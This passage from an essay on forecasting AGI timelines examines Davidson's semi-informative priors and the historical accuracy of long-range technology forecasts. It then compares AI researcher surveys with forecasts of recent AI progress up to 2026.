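Davidson did not test his method on past technologies. Powered flight is a simple test case because we know when it succeeded, and people can reasonably disagree about when the attempts began. The table shows the chance of a crewed, powered aeroplane within ten years, as someone might have calculated it at the end of 1902.

| Start date of counting | Laplace's rule | First-trial probability 1/300 |
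|---|---|---|
| Chinese kites, about 400 BCE | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| First dirigible, 1852 | 16% | 2.8% |
| The Wrights' first experiments, 1899 | 71% | 3.2% |

The best forecast comes from applying Laplace's rule with the latest start date, when the Wrights began their work. But only someone who already knew they would succeed had a good reason to start counting then. The rule would have given equally good odds to every inventor with no real prospect of success who began building a flying machine in 1899.

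Fluent language, one of the abilities that the Dartmouth proposal hoped to give machines, provides another test of the method. At the end of 2012, a forecaster using a first-trial probability of 1/300 would have given machines a 2.7% chance of achieving it within ten years. ChatGPT came out within that period, in November 2022. Language is only part of AGI, so the forecaster could have justified a higher first-trial probability for language, but the method doesn't determine how much higher.

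Two successes that the formula thought unlikely don't refute it, since I picked both from technologies that now exist.

Testing the 1/300 figure properly would require a list of goals drawn up before the results were known. At 1/300, only about 21% of such goals should succeed within 78 years, the average time in Davidson's list of successes. For every success that quick, there should be nearly four goals that took longer or remain unreached. Davidson suggests starting with what people in 1920 expected to matter in the twentieth century.

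### Is the first-trial probability invented?

Critics can fairly say that the first-trial probability, the most important number in the method, is made up. Lowering it from 1/50 to 1/3,000 reduces the calendar-year forecast from 12% to 0.5%. Davidson largely agrees, calling all his arguments for the number fairly weak, and thinks a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more. He responds that simpler rules also assume a first-trial probability. Laplace's rule uses 1/2, which is much harder to defend than 1/300. That is a reason to prefer Davidson's method to Laplace's, but not to trust an estimate of 8% over one of 3% or 15%.

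Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out that the choice of reference classes greatly affects the result, and that people can propose an alternative to any class. Reviewers of Davidson's report suggested hard business problems and ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold. Starting from alchemy gives a much lower probability than starting from antibiotics. Davidson replies that several imperfect classes are better than none, and that alchemy should be given an earlier start date and a higher chance of being impossible. Alchemists had no example of what they were trying to do, whereas human brains show that general intelligence can exist.

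His reply narrows the choice of reference class but doesn't settle it, because deciding that AGI resembles antibiotics more than alchemy already requires a view about AI. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that disputes over whether AGI would transform society are mostly about the history and future of technological change, not the technologies themselves. The choice of reference class is an example, since two people can agree on every fact about current AI and still choose different classes.

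### Progress is not a series of coin tosses

The formula treats each year as a separate draw with the same unknown chance of success, which makes 1957 the most likely single year for AGI. But research builds on earlier work, and nobody could have built AGI in 1957. Davidson therefore tried a version in which AGI needs several independent parts, each with its own first-trial probability, while keeping the chance of success in the first century the same. The chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two parts and to 6.9% with a hundred. Requiring more parts makes early success less likely, so more of the century's probability falls in later years.

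This answers the objection only for someone who doesn't know which parts are finished. Suppose a forecaster knows that three independent parts are still missing and applies Laplace's rule to each. Each has a 20% chance of being solved by 2036, so the chance of solving all three is 0.2³, or 0.8%. The chance is higher if solving one part helps with the others. Davidson deliberately leaves out such knowledge because a person isolated since 1956 wouldn't have it.

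### The same forecast at the end of 2026

Six more years have passed without a system that clearly meets the definition of AGI. Counting only calendar years, *n* is now 70 and *m* is 10.

| Start date and first-trial probability | Chance by 2036, from the end of 2020 | Chance by 2036, from the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1956, Laplace's 1/2 | 20% | 12% |
| 1956, 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1956, 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% |
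| 1956, 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| 10,000 years before 2020, Laplace's 1/2 | 0.16% | 0.10% |

Most of the fall comes from the approaching deadline. With a 16-year window each time, the 1/300 version falls only from 4.22% to 4.16%. But it still falls every year until someone builds AGI, whatever else AI achieves. The formula gives 2.6% even though AI now writes most of the leading laboratories' code, and it would give the same figure if AI had made no progress since 2020.

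Davidson's combined forecast similarly drops from 8% to 4.6% if AGI has not arrived by the end of 2025 and his growth forecasts stay the same. He meant it as a starting point that people should adjust for what they know about AI itself.

The adjustment can easily outweigh the prior. Suppose a forecaster thinks the progress since 2020 was ten times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't. Multiplying the prior odds by ten raises the probability from 2.6% to about 21%. If the factor is a hundred, the probability rises to about 73%. The factor has to come from evidence about what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving, because it can't be derived from a count of past failures.

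## How good have forecasts made decades ahead been?

Adjusting Davidson's base rate for recent progress in AI takes judgement, so it would help to know how good people's judgement has been when forecasting decades ahead. Few people have checked, partly because the results take decades to arrive and partly because most old forecasts are too vague to score.

In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser looked for evidence on forecasts made at least ten years ahead, to find out how much a grant-maker could trust its own long-range forecasts. He reported in Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that he had learned very little. A 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 is hard to score, because it is unclear whether the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 counts. A 1980 forecast that world population would be 6.35 billion in 2000 is much easier to score.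 The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was about 4% too high.

Even the clear forecasts rarely came with a probability. Getting half of them right is a good record for someone who was 50% confident in each, but a poor one for someone who was 90% confident. Muehlhauser also found that he usually couldn't compare forecasts with a simple rule, such as extending the existing trend, so a long list of successes might only mean that the forecaster chose easy questions. He commissioned a new study of long-range forecasts, aiming for at least 400, and found its results hard to learn from too.

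### Nuclear weapons and borders, 25 years later

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems by asking for probabilities on questions with clear answers. In 1988 and 1997 he asked people how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers and confirm it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about border changes. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored the answers after the last 25-year forecasts came due in 2022.

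The *Brier score* measures a forecast's accuracy as the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives 90% to an event scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that changed within 25 years | 12% | 23% |
| Average score of specialists | 0.034 | 0.097 |
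| Average score of other forecasters | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Score from always giving the average rate | About 0.08 | About 0.13 |

Both groups did better than a forecast of the average rate, which nobody could have known in advance. Specialists in nuclear weapons did much better than other forecasters, while specialists in borders had no advantage. When the nuclear specialists put a country's chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others, so they were not just raising more alarms. Errors grew with the length of the forecast, about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons.

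A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, measures how well forecasters distinguished countries that would declare themselves nuclear powers within 25 years from those that wouldn't. Given one country of each kind, specialists rated the future nuclear power as the more likely one about 97% of the time and other forecasters about 89%, compared with 50% for guessing.

These results are impressive for 25-year forecasts, but they rest on very little data. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and only three countries became declared nuclear powers: India, Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-changing subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance, and they acknowledge that the questions were easy and the period calm. The study is good evidence that forecasting 25 years ahead isn't always hopeless, but it doesn't show that anyone can do it for a technology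 that changes every few months.

The study also found that most people who started with an estimate of 10% or more raised it too little as the period grew. If an event has the same chance *f* of happening in each period, its chance of happening at least once in *T* periods is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*, so a 10% chance every five years gives a 41% chance over 25 years. The nuclear specialists came closest to this formula. Someone who gives AGI a 10% chance in the next five years and makes the same mistake would be too sceptical about the next 25, unless they had a reason to think the chance would fall.

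### What counts as a hit?

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compared past technology forecasts with what happened. A forecast could be scored only if it named a technology, an event and a time frame, according to *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (New Space Economy, 2026), which seems to describe the same project. Of nine features that might affect accuracy, only the forecast's method and time horizon made a statistically significant difference. Forecasts with shorter horizons were more accurate, and quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, did better than qualitative ones. Experts were good at predicting whether something would happen but less good at predicting when.

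Fye and colleagues found that when the forecasters got the timing wrong, they were as likely to expect an event too late as too early. This counts against the popular idea that technology forecasts always predict events too early. Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but the reason isn't clear from the data.

Forecasts about computing were also the most accurate in a list from 1967, in which Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener named a hundred innovations that they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked a panel of technologists and futurists to grade them. The panel judged fewer than half to be good and timely, but about 80% of those in computing and communication. If "very likely" means a chance of at least 80%, Kahn and Wiener were far too confident overall but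 about right in computing and communication. A likely reason is that computing had a steady trend to extend, whereas many of their other forecasts depended on new inventions.

Futurists who grade themselves report better results. The futures blog Hinesight puts the accuracy of forecasts by its author and his colleagues at about 67%. It also reports that Ray Kurzweil claimed 78% of his own predictions were exactly right and 3% were wrong. In 2022 the programmer Dan Luu graded Kurzweil's predictions much more strictly and put his accuracy at 7%.

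In the same year, the consultancy Arb Research graded predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb marked whether each prediction had come true and, separately, how difficult it had been to make. Holden Karnofsky, who commissioned the work, thought the overall record looked fine, although Heinlein's was poor. Luu thought the grading was too generous.

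Graders can differ this much even when they agree on the facts. Suppose a futurist predicts that by 2010 most homes will have a robot that cooks. This prediction has three parts: a date, a level of use and an ability. If each part of such predictions has an independent 60% chance of being right, a grader who gives credit for each part will report 60% accuracy. One who requires all three will report 0.6³, or 22%. One who ignores the date but requires the other two will report 0.6², or 36%. The graders also chose different predictions, and dropping the vague ones can raise or lower the result. An accuracy percentage therefore means little without the grading rule, and percentages that forecasters report for their own predictions deserve the least trust.

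### Is AI always twenty years away?

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined a collection of predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The predicted dates clustered 15 to 25 years after the predictions were made, with more than a third in that range. If people expect AI in about twenty years whatever year it is, their predictions are weak evidence of when it will arrive. People may choose twenty years because it is soon enough to matter to their audience and far enough away that nobody will check.

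Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. Katja Grace of AI Impacts later found that this result came from misreading a column of their spreadsheet, which recorded how people reached their predictions, not whether they were experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. It removes their evidence that expertise makes no difference, but the clustering doesn't depend on who counts as an expert.

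Surveys are better evidence than collected predictions, because people who volunteer a public prediction may be unusually excited about AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys from 2022 and 2023 and compares them with one from 2016. Researchers estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, without human help. This is a stricter standard than AGI because it includes physical work and cost. Another group answered a very similar question about when machines could take over every occupation. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the results of a December 2024 survey, which were not published until September 2026.

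| Survey | 50% chance for all tasks | Years ahead | 50% chance for all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

Between 2016 and 2024, researchers' forecast date for AI moved 19 years earlier. It would have moved eight years later if they always put AI a fixed number of years away. They were therefore responding to something, most obviously the release of ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Their latest forecast falls within the old cluster of 15 to 25 years away, which complicates using the cluster to dismiss the forecast or using the survey to vindicate the cluster.

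The dates haven't always moved earlier. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey in which newly contacted researchers gave a 50% chance by 2060, almost the same as in 2016. But people who had also answered in 2016 moved their date from 2062 to 2076. In a poll from 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom found a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050, which is close to the latest result, although the participants and the definition were different.

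### A question worth fifty years

The surveyed researchers put the dates in the table's last two columns 69 years apart in 2023 and 56 years apart in 2024. The gap is hard to explain because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues don't know why it exists. People who answered about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Picturing a surgeon may make full automation seem much less likely than thinking about "tasks" does.

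The form of the question also affects the forecast. Half the participants named the year by which the chance would reach 50%, and in 2023 their answers put that year 17 years away. The others gave the chance for fixed dates, such as 20 years ahead, and their answers implied a 50% chance in 34 years. The main results combine both forms.

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) pooled researchers' answers about tasks with their answers about occupations and got a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The usual headline from the 2023 survey is a 50% chance by 2047. Both are fair summaries of the answers, so a forecaster who cites only the headline is choosing one question wording over another without a good reason.

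The surveys have other weaknesses. Only 10% of the people invited in 2024 replied, and Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. Response rates in the 2023 survey were similar in most groups, which makes a skewed sample less likely but doesn't rule it out. Nobody can score the main forecast yet because high-level machine intelligence hasn't arrived.

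One of the smaller forecasts has already failed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, points out that the researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics. Their example was one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. In September 2026, less than two years after the survey, OpenAI published its AI agents' computer-checked solution to one of the seven.

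### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, compared forecasts from several groups with AI progress over the past 18 months. Superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that events they predicted within six months took six to 18 months.

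Todd also underestimated how fast AI would improve. In August 2025 he joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs to track what experts expect. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. Most of the panel predicted lower scores. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies passed $100 billion in July.

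The panel's experts disagreed widely about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in 2025 one quarter of them gave this an 81% chance, while another quarter gave it only 30%. If AI does solve one by then, the 81% forecast will earn a Brier score of 0.04 and the 30% forecast 0.49. Portfolio reports that the public expected slower progress than the experts in 71% of the panel's forecasts. Experts expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, and the public expected 10%. It is too early to tell which group is right, but Todd says most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, when the actual figure was 5.7%.

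A different selection of forecasts gives almost the opposite impression. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most prominent public predictions. Of the five it has settled, only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad came true. The failures include predictions that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five predictions are far too few to estimate a success rate, and people remember prominent predictions partly because they are extreme. Todd's comparison covers more forecasts and more kinds of forecaster, so it is better evidence about typical expectations.

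This is still less evidence than the number of questions suggests, because twenty questions that depend on one trend are closer to one test than to twenty. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or fall back to its earlier rate, so he often chose a figure halfway between. Progress stayed on the faster trend, and anyone who chose such figures would have been too low on mathematics, programming and time horizons at once. If the trend had slowed, the superforecasters might have turned out to be right.

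Superforecasters had also earned their reputation on other kinds of question. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which they judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. That is a large advantage, but the events were less than a year away, and most political questions don't involve anything that doubles every few months.

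### Too bold and too timid

Forecasts have been both too bold and too conservative over long and short periods, so the record doesn't support a simple rule that people overestimate the long run and underestimate the short run. Kahn and Wiener expected too much of the next 33 years, and most recent forecasters expected too little of the next 18 months. But the survey forecast of 2054, made thirty years ahead, was much too conservative, and Cotra's biological anchors also now seem to have given too late a date. The short-term prediction that AI would outsmart every human by the end of 2025 was too bold. Outside AI, von Foerster's population formula was too bold and the 1903 editorial was far too conservative.

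The accuracy of these forecasts depended more on what people were forecasting. Kahn and Wiener's list covered fields from medicine to farming, and many items on it required inventions that might never come. Benchmark scores and company revenues already have a recent trend, so people forecasting them go wrong mainly by misjudging its speed, and AI's trend sped up. Kahn and Wiener did well in computing, where they also had a trend to follow.

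There is also a large difference between what a machine can do and what people do with it. The prediction about radiologists failed because hospitals still employ them, which depends on the work as well as the software. Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. A forecaster can therefore underestimate progress on test scores and overestimate the effect on jobs without contradiction. Moving every date earlier in response to the past 18 months would adjust forecasts of use to correct errors in forecasts of capability. Todd's own median forecast of revenue for the leading AI companies at the end of 2026, $225 billion, may have been too high.

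The size of a forecast's error also depends on the measure used. Todd's FrontierMath forecast was off by more than 60 percentage points, which looks very bad, but its timing was off by three to four years. A four-year error in a forecast for 2060 would look very good. Some of the apparent difference between good and bad forecasts comes from measuring some errors in percentage points and others in decades.

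### Forecasts for the next century

Nobody has measured whether people can make calibrated forecasts a century or more ahead, because no collection of century-long forecasts with stated probabilities is old enough to check. A forecaster is *calibrated* if the events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. It takes roughly a hundred forecasts to distinguish a calibrated forecaster from one whose "10%" events happen 20% of the time, and more if the same war or invention could decide many of them together.

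Tetlock and colleagues have collected a few forecasts made decades ahead. In 1997, participants estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years, and the last of these forecasts comes due in 2097. Nuclear specialists gave an average of 11% for 25 years and 40% for a century, while the other participants gave 18% and 42%. If the risk were constant, 11% over 25 years would imply 37% over a century, close to the specialists' 40%. The other participants' 18% would imply 55%, so they seem to have raised their estimates too little for the longer period.

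The specialists have the better record so far, but that helps very little with the forecast for the century, because both groups gave nearly the same answer for it. Their record is also fragile, because they would have scored worse than everyone else if a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007. Even in 2097, the outcome of one question about one event can't show whether anybody is calibrated.

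AI might make it possible to test long-range forecasting methods without waiting decades for the outcomes. Hindustan Times reports that AI systems have matched superforecasters on one set of questions, and that developers test their systems on past events by giving them only data from before the event. In principle, someone could train a model only on text written before 1926 and score its hundred-year forecasts now. They would have to keep every later fact out of the training data, and they would have far less text than is used to train today's models.
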